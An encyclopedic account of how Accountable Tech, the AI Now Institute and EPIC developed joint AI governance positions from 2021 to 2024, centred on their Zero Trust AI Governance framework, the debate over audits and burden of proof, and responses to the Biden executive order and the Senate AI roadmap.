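# Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC: their joint work on AI governance, 2023 to 2026

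## How the three groups came to write together, 2021 to July 2023

Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are US advocacy and research groups that press for binding rules on technology companies. On 10 August 2023 they jointly published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a seven-page framework for lawmakers and regulators. They have since taken common positions on AI policy in Congress, the states and the White House, sometimes as co-authors and sometimes only as signatories alongside many other organizations.

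The three groups oppose self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own rules, often through voluntary commitments. They want bright-line rules instead, which plainly forbid or require something, so that anyone can see a breach without weighing risks case by case. One example is a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, as opposed to a requirement to manage its risks. The groups also want to shift the burden of proving whether a system is harmful from the public and regulators to the company behind it. Each group had argued for some version of these positions before August 2023, though they started from different subjects and disagreed about how useful audits are.

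### The three organizations

EPIC, the oldest of the three groups, opened in Washington in 1994 and works on privacy and civil liberties through research, advocacy and lawsuits. Ben Winters, a senior counsel, spoke for EPIC on AI in 2023.

The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, studies the social effects of AI and of the industry that makes it. It was based at New York University until mid-2022, when it became independent. It takes no money from corporate donors. Its main spokespeople in 2023 were Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, its managing director at the time.

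Accountable Tech, the youngest of the three, launched in May 2020 with a plan for how social media platforms should limit misinformation in that year's presidential election. It campaigns more than it does research. In May 2023, according to its *About Our Impact*, it flew a banner reading "Protect Abortion Privacy" over Google's developer conference during the chief executive's keynote. Nicole Gill was its executive director, and co-founder Jesse Lehrich gave its public statement on AI that August.

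### The surveillance advertising petition

The earliest documented link between future co-authors is a petition that has little to do with AI. Accountable Tech (2021) announced it in September 2021. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to ban surveillance advertising, which is the business of tracking people across websites and apps, building profiles of them and selling ads aimed at each person. The FTC enforces US consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department.

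In its *Petition for Rulemaking to Prohibit Surveillance Advertising* (2021), Accountable Tech described how a firm with a huge user base can extract more data than its rivals, merge it across its businesses, and use the advantage to shut competitors out, which brings in still more data. By the petition's figures, Facebook and Google held about three-quarters of the US digital ad market, and Amazon brought the total to roughly 90%. Accountable Tech argued that lawsuits over single abuses would never stop this cycle, because each part reinforces the others. It asked for an outright ban on using personal data to deliver ads, which would still have let advertisers match an ad to a search query or to the page a person was reading.

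The FTC Act outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and, separately, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Accountable Tech relied on the competition power, which lets the FTC write rules by the ordinary procedure for federal agencies. Consumer protection rules have to pass through extra steps that Congress added in 1975. The approach was weak on precedent, because the FTC had used its competition power to make a rule only once, in 1967, for the men's and boys' tailored clothing trade. Accountable Tech argued that the FTC still had the power despite rarely using it, and cited a 1973 appeals court ruling and a 2020 law review article co-written by Lina Khan, who by then chaired the FTC.

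The FTC invited public comments on 27 December 2021, in a notice reproduced in Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 27, 2021* (2021). EPIC replied on 26 January 2022, the last day, with a white paper written jointly with the consumer group Consumer Reports. EPIC (2022) presented the paper as support for the petition, and the paper did share the petition's aim. But Consumer Reports and EPIC (2022) based their legal case on unfair practices, the FTC's traditional basis for privacy work, rather than on competition. They added that they would strongly support the competition route if the FTC thought it better.

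They wanted a data minimization rule, under which a company could collect, use or disclose data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service a person had asked for. Anything beyond that was "secondary" use. Their preferred rule would have banned all secondary use, with narrow exceptions. As fallbacks, they proposed a ban on particular secondary uses, such as behavioral advertising, or, weaker still, a right to opt out. The ban at the center of Accountable Tech's petition was therefore only part of what EPIC wanted. The white paper also says that self-regulation "has not been and will never be sufficient" to protect consumers, a statement that would fit unchanged in the 2023 framework.

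In comments filed the same day, however, IAB (2022), the trade body for online advertising, urged the FTC to deny the petition and called the proposed rulemaking "misguided and wasteful".

This first contact was slight. Accountable Tech's *Dozens of Key Stakeholders Formally Urge FTC to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022) has 29 entries, including Amnesty International, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the search company DuckDuckGo, and EPIC shares its entry with Consumer Reports. When the FTC took up commercial surveillance in 2022, it considered a trade regulation rule, which falls under its power over unfair practices and is the instrument EPIC had argued for.

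### AI Now at the FTC

AI Now is not on the list of supporters. By then, three of its leading people were working for the FTC, which had to decide on the petition. In November 2021 the agency announced that Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's faculty director, would become senior adviser on AI to Chair Khan, and that Kak and Myers West would join as senior advisers on the same subject. They would be part of an informal "AI Strategy Group" and advise staff across the agency on emerging technology. The announcement does not mention the petition.

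The advisers' year in government influenced AI Now's later work. ChatGPT came out in their last month at the FTC. Writing about that period in 2023, they concluded that policymakers did not need to start from scratch, because AI companies were already subject to consumer protection, competition and civil rights law.

### The Landscape report

Kak and Myers West included that lesson in a long report, *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (11 April 2023; hereafter "the Landscape report"). It contains the fullest statement of the ideas that the three groups would share in August, and it starts from a claim about ownership: "There is no AI without Big Tech."

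Kak and Myers West give three reasons for the claim. First, large firms have a data advantage, because those that watch the most people gather the best material for building consumer AI products. Second, they have a computing advantage, because training and running large models takes chips, data centers and scarce engineers, and only a handful of companies own that infrastructure. AI startups rent it from them, which makes the startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". As an example of how owners can use this position, Kak and Myers West cite press reports that Microsoft had threatened to stop supplying Bing search data to customers building rivals to GPT-4. Third, large firms have a geopolitical advantage, because once officials see AI companies as assets in a race with China, restraining the companies looks like harming the country.

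The AI Now Institute derived four strategic priorities from this diagnosis. The most important for the later framework is to make companies show that they are not doing harm, so that the public and regulators no longer have to find the harm afterwards. Kak and Myers West support this by comparing AI with finance. The actions of banks and large AI companies have effects that spread widely and are hard to predict, and the worst of them fall on people who are already badly off. After several financial crises, they write, most people accept that financial firms must demonstrate that they comply with the rules and are limiting the damage they might do. They add that governments regulate food and medicine in a similar way. The comparison is brief and leaves open how AI companies would show that they are not doing harm, which banks do largely through audits and drug companies through trials. Testing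 is still necessary when the burden of proof shifts, but the shift changes who must do it and what happens if nobody does.

Another priority in the Landscape report is to address privacy, competition and AI together. The report illustrates the risk of separating them with Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit tracking by other companies. Google presented the plan as a privacy measure, but the report predicts that it would strengthen Google's own hold on user data and deprive its competitors of data. By the same reasoning, data minimization both protects people from surveillance and reduces the largest firms' data advantage. The report thus connects two arguments that had remained separate in the petition, where Accountable Tech had treated tracking as a competition problem and EPIC had treated it as a privacy problem.

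The remaining priorities are about tactics. Advocates should notice when industry has captured a policy and made it ineffective, and change course. They should also look beyond legislation, to worker organizing and even shareholder votes. For example, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, an order of nuns, had used shareholder proposals to press Microsoft over human rights and facial recognition.

Kak and Myers West then list seven "windows for action", areas where they thought change was possible soon:

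1. Reduce the data advantage, through data minimization rules and merger reviews that take data into account.
2. Strengthen competition law, in part by passing the antitrust bills left over from the 2021–2022 Congress.
3. Regulate ChatGPT, Google's Bard and other large models, with documentation duties and no exemption for "general-purpose" AI.
4. Displace audits as the main policy response to harmful AI.
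5. Stop biometric surveillance, such as face and emotion recognition, from spreading quietly into cars and virtual reality.
6. Curb the surveillance of workers, and put the burden of proof on employers and developers.
7. Keep trade agreements from blocking national rules on algorithms and competition.

In the Landscape report, Kak and Myers West also thank Ben Winters of EPIC, one of eighteen people who commented on sections of the draft, and cite an Accountable Tech poll from March 2023 in a footnote on social media and young people's health. Such thanks and citations are ordinary in a small field, but the acknowledgment shows that Winters had read at least part of the argument some months before he put his name to a similar one.

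### The disagreement over audits

The call to displace audits comes from people who want more accountability, and it depends on distinguishing audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its systems. In a second-party audit, a contractor does so for a fee; PwC and Deloitte both sell this service. In a third-party audit, the examiners are journalists, academics or others who have no contract with the company. The AI Now Institute gives third-party audits a good deal of credit in its chapter on algorithmic accountability. Gender Shades, a study of commercial face-analysis software, and ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that scores criminal defendants both did much to start public campaigns.

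Kak and Myers West object to building a whole policy around auditing. An audit needs a standard to measure against, and they found no agreement on which harms count or how to define them. They cite the European Union's Digital Services Act, which they describe as the first law to require algorithmic audits of the tech industry. It requires companies to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase so broad that auditors can focus on whatever is least awkward for the client. Deloitte had already offered its own methods to fill the gap. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, had said she would never audit Facebook because the harms were too scattered for any template to catch. A regulator's inspection is different. When Australia's competition authority examined the algorithms of the travel site Trivago, it had a specific legal breach in mind and could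 question executives as well as examine code.

Kak and Myers West also object that when a law opens company data to outside researchers and then waits for them to find problems, the work falls to the people with the least money. Such a law also leaves the company in control of access. In 2021, for example, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on Facebook.

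Industry has been keen on audits. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022 that "prescriptive regulation" was premature and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. Microsoft backed a Washington state law that required audits of facial recognition, at a time when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using it. These examples are decent evidence of what companies prefer, but weaker evidence that audits fail when backed by a strong law. Kak and Myers West concede that audits would ideally exist alongside clear standards and outright prohibitions, but they object that legislators kept proposing audits alone.

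Two days after the Landscape report appeared, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested comments on audits, assessments and certifications for AI. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), dated 12 June and signed by Winters and a law clerk, Kabbas Azhar, welcomed the inquiry and called it "a critical moment" for robust policy on audits and impact assessments. An impact assessment is a written account of what a system is for, what data it uses, whom it could hurt and what its owner has done about that.

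EPIC wanted any business using an automated system to make or inform decisions about people to disclose the system's purpose, its capabilities and limits, its inputs and logic, and the sources of its data. The business should also audit the system every year for accuracy, bias and disparate impact, which means unequal effects on protected groups, intended or not. EPIC compared five existing or proposed assessment schemes in a table, including a mandatory one for the Canadian government and the proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act. Kak and Myers West had named the same bill as part of the trend that worried them.

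EPIC's comments contain many warnings. Its short notice about them (2023) repeats the praise but leaves out the warnings, which strengthens the impression that the two texts conflict. Citing the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, EPIC argued in the comments that compliance in privacy law has often become merely symbolic, with companies producing risk assessments and policies that shield them from liability and change little else. It cautioned against quality certificates, which could lead consumers to think an AI system is free of risk. Asked how government might encourage companies to document their systems well, EPIC began its answer with "Require it." It also wanted independent third-party investigations, and said that no system should go into use without rigorous independent testing. It placed the burden of fixing harm on "the creators and users of such products", by which it meant businesses,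 such as an employer that buys hiring software.

EPIC and AI Now agreed about self-regulation and the burden of proof, but differed on what an audit can do once the law requires it. EPIC thought a good legal standard could make auditing effective, and proposed that auditors measure systems against the substance of anti-discrimination law rather than a procedural checklist. That is a fair answer to AI Now's complaint about missing standards, at least for discrimination, where a body of law already exists. It does less for harms that no statute defines, and it does not address the market power that Kak and Myers West regarded as the root of the problem. EPIC also wanted public money for independent auditors, which would ease the problem of cost.

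The comments do not propose banning particular uses of AI or breaking up companies. Part of the reason is surely that NTIA had asked about audits and EPIC answered the question. In January 2022, EPIC had been ready to ask the FTC for prohibitions. The groups differed in their priorities, and a joint text could accommodate this by keeping independent audits as one duty among several.

### Summer 2023

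The three groups gained a common opponent on 21 July, when the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to voluntary commitments. The law firm Mintz (2023) counted eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. Among other things, the companies promised to test the security of their systems before release, share information about risks, report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and research ways of marking AI-generated content. EPIC observed in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to these promises. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said that "voluntary commitments are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and called on Congress and federal regulators for enforceable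 rules.

At the urging of the White House, leading AI companies had agreed to a public test of their models that August at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Accountable Tech (2023) described it as the largest AI "red teaming" event ever held, where red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The testers would be outsiders, as in a third-party audit, but they would be there because the companies had agreed to it. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC timed their framework for the day before the event and offered it as "an Antidote to Self-Regulation".

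The public record does not show who first suggested writing the framework together or who drafted which part. The framework names no individual authors. The joint press release quotes Lehrich, Myers West and Winters without giving any of them a role in the writing, and Accountable Tech says in its own history only that it "partnered with" the other two groups. The only individual credit is in a CyberScoop news story, *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*, where the reporter Tonya Riley calls Winters "one of the authors".

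## What Zero Trust AI Governance proposed in August 2023, and what it took from the Landscape report

In the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), in the version on Accountable Tech's website, the three groups first describe an "arms race" among a few large companies that rush unsafe products to market, such as chatbots that confidently state falsehoods. They say executives of these companies call for regulation in public but lobby against it in private. The groups then propose three principles. Officials should start by enforcing existing laws. New rules should be bold, easy to administer and bright-line. Companies should have to prove, at every stage of an AI system's life, that it is not harmful.

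CyberScoop covered the launch as a push against the self-regulatory approach then gaining support in Washington. Winters told its reporter that the groups wanted to "flip the premise" that companies can be trusted to regulate themselves. Another press article that month, excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, presented the framework as a call for lawmakers to regulate AI themselves.

### Existing law first

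The first principle lists seven statutes, covering civil rights, voting, housing, credit, credit reporting, equal pay and disability, that the groups want agencies to apply whenever an AI tool automates unlawful discrimination. On consumer protection, they praise the FTC for making companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data, a penalty they think can deter violations. On competition, they want the FTC and the Justice Department to pursue exclusive deals, harmful data acquisitions and tying (making customers take one product to get another).

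All this had official backing from the FTC and three other federal enforcement bodies, which had said jointly in April 2023 that they would apply their existing powers to automated systems.

An agency cannot simply enforce its view of an open legal question, so on Section 230 the groups asked officials to argue for a position in court instead. Section 230 is the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. Someone libeled in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it, but generally not Facebook. With a chatbot, the company's own system composes the text, so it is unclear whether there is any "other person" to blame. Kak and Myers West had listed this in April among the legal questions that ChatGPT raised. By August the three groups were arguing that the law should not protect generative AI, and they cited the lawmakers who wrote it in support.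 They asked policymakers to file briefs in cases that would settle the matter, and mentioned defamation suits over ChatGPT and a man who took his own life after a chatbot persuaded him to.

### The bright-line rules

The second principle begins with five uses of AI that the groups would ban outright:

- emotion recognition, or any use of biometrics to infer a person's psychological state
- predictive policing
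- identifying people at a distance by their biometrics, for example with face recognition cameras in the street
- social scoring
- fully automated decisions to hire, fire or manage workers, even if they are independent contractors

The framework does not define these terms, and a statute would have to. "Predictive policing", for example, could mean either software that scores individuals or a map of last month's burglaries.

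Zero Trust AI Governance would also let companies collect or process sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product or service that the person had requested. It would ban surveillance advertising, most secondary uses of personal data, and any collection of biometric data in education, workplaces, housing or hiring. These limits combined proposals from Accountable Tech's petition and EPIC's white paper with Consumer Reports. Kak and Myers West had already cited both in a single footnote as examples of a new generation of data minimization rules.

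In the same chapter of the Landscape report, Kak and Myers West blamed the weak effect of European data protection law on vague standards such as "necessity", which let companies argue, for example, that advertising revenue is a reasonable purpose. They preferred prohibitions tied to a type of data or a place. The biometric rule is a bright line by that standard, because an inspector can see whether a school scans faces. The rule on sensitive data still depends on what is "strictly necessary", although tying it to a service the person requested leaves less room for argument.

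The groups' most drastic proposal would bar dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI offerings. Companies rent computing power from these providers to train and run large models. The groups name Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which they say have captured a $500 billion market. The proposal is a form of structural separation, which prevents a firm that controls key infrastructure from also owning businesses that depend on it. The groups cite American precedents in railroads, banking and telecommunications. Applied in 2023, the rule would presumably have forced Google to choose between its cloud business and its Bard chatbot, and Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

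Two further bans would stop "gatekeepers" from favoring their own AI products and from using business customers' private data to compete with them.

The groups argue for separation partly on safety grounds. They write that companies that own both the infrastructure and the models rush out unsafe products to keep the advantage of being first. That is plausible, but the framework gives no evidence that developers without a cloud business would move more slowly, and they would have rivals too. The competition argument is stronger, because a startup that rents its computers from a competitor is plainly in a weak position.

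### What companies would have to prove

Under the third principle, the makers of large AI models and automated decision systems would have duties before and after release. Before release, a company would document how it looks for reasonably foreseeable harms and what it proposes to do about them, "where that is possible". It would also show that it complies with the law and that the system works as intended and advertised. Regulators could demand further tests or changes. Once they approved the system, a public version of the documentation would go into a federal database.

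The groups propose that every system provide at least the five protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document the White House published in 2022. These are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative.

After release, the company would assess the system's effects on civil rights and data privacy every year, with audits by independent third parties, and publish the assessments in a central repository. It would have to run a complaint process, report serious risks quickly, tell users when they are dealing with AI, and explain the system's main parameters. Makers of generative AI would also follow new standards for provenance, a record of where an image or recording came from and whether AI made or altered it. The groups concede that such standards are "far from a panacea". The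 groups would also ban using generative AI to spread deepfake sexual images without consent, deceive people to keep them from voting, or impersonate someone for gain or to cause harm.

### The debt to the Landscape report

The table compares the two documents. "Added" marks items that are not among the Landscape report's four priorities or seven windows for action, even if one of that report's chapters touches on the subject.

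| | Subject | Landscape report, April 2023 | Framework, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | Burden of proof | On companies, as in finance | On companies, as with new drugs |
| | Existing law | Enforce it against generative AI | First principle, with statutes named |
| | Audits | Not the primary response | Not the main safeguard, but required yearly |
| | Emotion recognition, automated firing | "Red lines" around both | Both banned, firing only if "fully automated" |
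| Added | Section 230 | Open question in a chapter | Should not protect generative AI |
| | Deepfakes, provenance of media | Not a priority | Bans on some uses; new standards |
| | Notice to users | Discussed for workers; judged insufficient alone | Required generally |
| Left out | Trade agreements | One of the seven windows | Absent |
| | Worker and shareholder organizing | Part of the fourth priority | Absent |

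The cloud proposal is hard to place in such a table. It turns the report's argument about computing power into a specific ban, and Kak and Myers West had written a chapter on structural reform of the largest firms.

Some of the Landscape report's wording also appears in the framework. "Toxic competition" is a chapter title in the report and a phrase in the framework. Kak and Myers West call finance "a useful corollary", and the framework's passage on drugs has the heading "A Useful Corollary". The explanations of first- and second-party audits also match. These similarities don't prove who wrote the framework, but they suggest that it drew on AI Now's text.

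Most of the omissions fit the framework's audience of lawmakers, who don't file shareholder proposals, for example. The reason for dropping trade is less clear, because the AI Now Institute had warned that trade agreements could guarantee secrecy for source code and algorithms and so undercut transparency laws. Such agreements could undercut a rule like the framework's public database.

Zero Trust AI Governance rejects any regime that relies primarily on auditing, especially by the company's own staff or paid contractors. The groups argue that such regimes strengthen industry leaders and overburden small businesses. The framework still requires an independent audit every year, with full access to the system's data and its API, the channel through which other software sends it queries. The audit is one check on a system that has already met other tests.

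This answers several of AI Now's complaints. Auditors would measure systems against civil rights and privacy, companies could not deny them access, and the results would be public. But the groups do not say who would choose and pay the auditors. If companies hired their own auditors to meet the yearly requirement, these would be second-party audits, which the groups distrust.

### An example: screening job applicants

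The framework only briefly mentions software that screens job applicants, as a system that needs its own kind of testing, but the example is useful for showing how the rules fit together. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads résumés, scores video interviews and ranks the candidates for an employer.

The groups would ban the vendor from inferring nervousness or enthusiasm from faces and voices, and from collecting biometric data in hiring for any other reason. The employer could not let the tool reject people with no human involved. The groups would also bar the vendor from most secondary uses of the applicants' data, such as selling it to a data broker.

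A tool that ranks résumés for a human recruiter could stay on the market if the vendor first showed that it works. If the vendor advertises that high-ranked candidates do the job better, it would need evidence for that claim. The vendor would also have to look for foreseeable harms, such as lower scores for people with employment gaps due to illness or childcare, explain how it would reduce them, and show that the tool complies with employment discrimination and disability law.

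Once the tool was in use, the yearly assessments and audits would begin, and they would be published. Kak and Myers West describe how HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, commissioned an independent audit and then misrepresented its breadth. The audit had not covered the facial analysis and performance predictions that critics had attacked the company for. Having the full assessment in a public repository would make such misrepresentation harder.

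One weak point is the word "fully" in the ban on fully automated hiring. A recruiter who accepts the system's top ten names every time is making the decision only formally. Kak and Myers West had warned in April that people tend to defer to automated advice, and that a human reviewer can lend legitimacy to a flawed system and then take the blame for it. Zero Trust AI Governance is less strict than the bright lines they wanted around the decisions themselves.

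The other weak point is the word "user". The framework gives users the right to notice, explanations and a way to complain, but the user of a screening tool is the employer, while the applicant is the person being screened. The AI Now Institute drew this distinction a year later, in its study of drug regulation. A statute would have to name applicants explicitly. Even then, applicants may not ask for a human alternative for fear of seeming difficult, as Kak and Myers West note about laws in Illinois and New York City.

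### The comparison with new drugs

The groups illustrate the burden of proof with the process for bringing a drug to the American market. A company screens thousands of compounds, tests a few on animals, and asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test a drug on people. After three phases of trials, it applies to sell the drug for a particular use. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, according to the framework, so the company pays for the evidence knowing that the drug will probably fail.

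The groups add that this is "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", and Winters told CyberScoop that they were not endorsing a new regulator. But they refer to "approval" twice without saying who could grant or refuse it. Of their three examples, only the tool that detects early signs of disease has an obvious candidate, the FDA, which already oversees some medical AI as medical devices. For a hiring tool, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces discrimination law but does not license software. No federal agency had an approval role for general-purpose language models in 2023.

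Their silence may have been tactical. The framework lists asking Congress for a new agency as one of the industry's delaying tactics, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had done so at a Senate hearing in May. But giving the job to an existing agency would also require a new law and a lot of money. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the FTC's budget as $430 million in 2023 and the FDA's as $7.2 billion in 2024.

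No general-purpose model could meet the standard of "not harmful" if it were read literally. No drug is harmless either. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use, and the company and the agency agree in advance on the outcomes that a trial will measure. A general-purpose model has no single stated use. The same model may draft a cover letter, explain a diagnosis and write a fraudulent email, and no trial could cover every request. The framework's detailed duties require much less than the principle does. Companies would have to look for foreseeable harms, document them, reduce them where possible, obey the law and advertise honestly, all of which they could do.

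AI Now reached a similar view. It had begun studying the FDA at the start of 2023, months before the framework came out, and gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to discuss the model. It published an interim memo, *FDA for AI* (2024), in January 2024 and the full study that August. The study takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI, and calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It concludes that FDA-style review is best suited to particular applications, where a regulator can test whether a product is safe and does its job. For the general-purpose models underneath, identifying all possible harms in advance may be intractable, and financial regulation may be a better guide because it addresses risks across a whole system. At a minimum, regulators need clear documentation from the makers of those models, including documentation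 of the training data.

With that conclusion, AI Now returns to the Landscape report's comparison with finance. The conclusion also supports the job-screening case more than the large language model case. *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, extends the analogy more readily, applying the FDA's model specifically to foundation models, the large models on which other products are built.

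The study adds two things that the framework mostly lacks. First, it explains why the FDA is powerful. A company cannot market a drug without the agency's approval, and the agency's influence drops sharply once a product is on sale. AI products need no such approval, so unless that changed, a duty of proof would depend on penalties, and AI Now observes that rich technology firms often treat fines as a budget item. Second, the study emphasizes whether products work. Congress made drug companies prove safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI Now thinks AI policy has concentrated on harm and neglected effectiveness. The framework does require evidence that a system works, but devotes only one sentence to it.

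### The case against

Two submissions to NTIA's 2023 inquiry into AI accountability challenge most of the framework's premises, although they respond to the agency's questions and not to the framework.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the largest American business lobby, wants rules in proportion to risk, and new ones only where existing law leaves a gap. It recommends the voluntary risk management guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It believes companies already have strong legal and reputational reasons to avoid harm. It has "strong apprehensions" about mandatory third-party audits because standards and qualified auditors are still scarce. It also argues that audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could drive small firms to merge or stay out of the market.

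The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The Chamber cites the same joint statement by federal agencies as the groups' allies do, and agrees that existing law covers much of AI. It says developers should not be able to shift all responsibility to their customers. It even praises financial supervision for catching risks before they hurt consumers, a point AI Now had made. They mainly disagree about what should be added to existing law, and whether it should be compulsory.

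Chilson and Rinehart go further in *Public Interest Comment*, a paper for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. They call markets the primary source of accountability, because companies that disappoint customers lose them. Before regulating, they argue, government should identify a specific market failure, show that it can improve matters, and count the costs. They also cite evidence that well-meant measures can disappoint. In one experiment, simpler privacy notices barely changed what people understood or shared, which is a reason to expect little from the framework's notice requirements. In another study, 73 research teams given the same data on immigration and public attitudes reached widely different results, and auditors of an AI system might disagree just as much.

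On hiring, Chilson and Rinehart point out that an employer who relies on a discriminatory AI tool is already liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The groups agree, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The market argument is also weakest in hiring, because the vendor's customer is the employer, and the applicant cannot respond to a bad tool by buying another. Chilson and Rinehart accept that effects on third parties can justify intervention, and a screening tool's effect on applicants is a clear example.

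They disagree with AI Now most directly about power, since they see "no evidence of monopolization or even concentrated market power" in AI. If they are right, the case for breaking up cloud and AI businesses fails. But the groups' argument is about infrastructure, which three firms dominate, and competition among AI products does not refute it.

The groups respond that governments have already tried the voluntary approach. In the Accountable Tech press release, Myers West pointed to "the past decade of tech-enabled crises", and Lehrich called the idea that AI is too complex to regulate a "fiction". Myers West also told a reporter that month that OpenAI's calls for regulation always include a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that exempts the products it already sells.

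The three groups address cost less fully. Their framework sets no size threshold for its duties of proof, and it does not include the public money for auditors that EPIC had requested in June. In its study, AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition between firms. A licensing system built on that model could strengthen the large companies that the cloud ban is meant to weaken.

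## From the framework to the shadow report, late 2023 to 2024

### The executive order and a reading list

On 30 October 2023, less than three months after the framework came out, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) describes it as a 20,000-word set of guidelines and directives for federal agencies. An executive order mostly tells the government what to do, so it could not impose the new prohibitions that the three groups wanted from Congress. A later president could also cancel it. Donald Trump did so, which Accountable Tech (2025) lamented.

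Two of the three groups welcomed the order the same day. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023), Nicole Gill applauded its safety standards, testing requirements and efforts against algorithmic discrimination. EPIC (2023) praised similar provisions, including a requirement that companies disclose safety test results to the federal government.

That reporting duty was the closest the order came to the framework's burden of proof, and it went further than July's voluntary commitments. But no agency gained the power to refuse a release, so companies had to report on their systems but did not have to prove anything about them. On privacy, the order supported technologies that protect personal data, whereas the groups had asked for legal limits on collecting it. The order included none of the five outright bans they had proposed and did not make cloud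 providers give up their AI businesses. In Progressive Hub's *Only a first step*, campaigners warned that the effort would fail on civil rights without real limits on police use of AI.

Industry was divided over the order. SIIA, a software trade association, was pleased with much of it and noted that it built on the voluntary commitments, which 15 companies had accepted by then. The Washington Times (2023) reported that technology companies and free-market advocates feared the order would stifle innovation.

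Four days after the signing, Barack Obama included the framework in a public list of books, articles and podcasts about AI. According to EPIC (2023), Obama said the works on the list had helped shape his perspective and offered "a range of viewpoints". The listing was good publicity for the framework, but it is not evidence of influence on policy, because Obama had left office almost seven years earlier and Biden had already signed the order.

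### The Insight Forums

Most of the framework needed legislation, and in the Senate the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, decided which bills reached a vote. In June 2023 Schumer said that traditional committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three other senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December.

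In *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) pieced together who attended the forums and what they discussed. The first forum brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman before more than 65 senators, who could not ask questions. Later sessions were smaller and covered subjects such as work, elections, privacy and national security.

None of the three groups took part, according to the senators' list of participants. (The "Epic" on the list is a health software company.) But some participants held similar views. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted employers to be required to show that AI tools are safe and equitable. At the forum on privacy and liability, many argued that Section 230 should not protect generative AI. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, an internet and telecommunications policy group, called there for a national privacy law based on data minimization.

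### The roadmap

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. It encouraged Congress to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure that came from an earlier national commission. Schumer said that defense might get a similar amount, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*.

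The roadmap is much less definite about regulation and mostly encourages committees to "consider", "explore" or "review" a subject. Still, it has more in common with the framework than its critics' reactions suggest. The senators wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights law to apply to AI. They supported a comprehensive privacy law that would address data minimization and asked committees to consider banning social scoring.

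The senators differed from the three groups on the burden of proof. They encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, which lets the companies set the standard. They asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. They also wanted to help startups compete, but did not address the market power of the largest AI companies.

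AI Now and EPIC first responded to the Senate AI roadmap separately. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes a statement by AI Now's Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who said that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They repeated that companies should show that their products are safe before releasing them, and warned that the $32 billion might strengthen the firms that own AI infrastructure. EPIC, in *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), called the document a roadmap for developing AI rather than regulating it.

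### The shadow report

On 20 May, five days after the roadmap, the three groups and ten others published a joint response, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), or "the shadow report". Friends of the Earth's copy lists the 13 contributors, including the racial justice group Color of Change, the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law and the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute. Others, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the linguist Emily Bender, only signed it. EPIC (2024) counted 53 organizations and individuals in all. The chapters don't name their authors, so it is unclear which parts the three groups wrote.

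In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Myers West and three other contributors, who had put the shadow report together in a hurry. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change said that while the forums were still going on, they already expected the Senate's report to fall short. Color of Change is the only one of the 13 contributors on the senators' list of participants.

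The contributors call analyzing the roadmap in depth "futile" and instead set out eleven policy areas, usually with a page or two of argument followed by a list of publications under the heading "Mountains of Evidence". The lists contain 206 linked resources, from law review articles to news stories and the contributors' own papers. The contributors do not grade this evidence, and they list some works more than once, including a paper on algorithmic wage discrimination that appears three times. But the lists support their main point, that Congress had plenty of evidence to work with before the first forum began.

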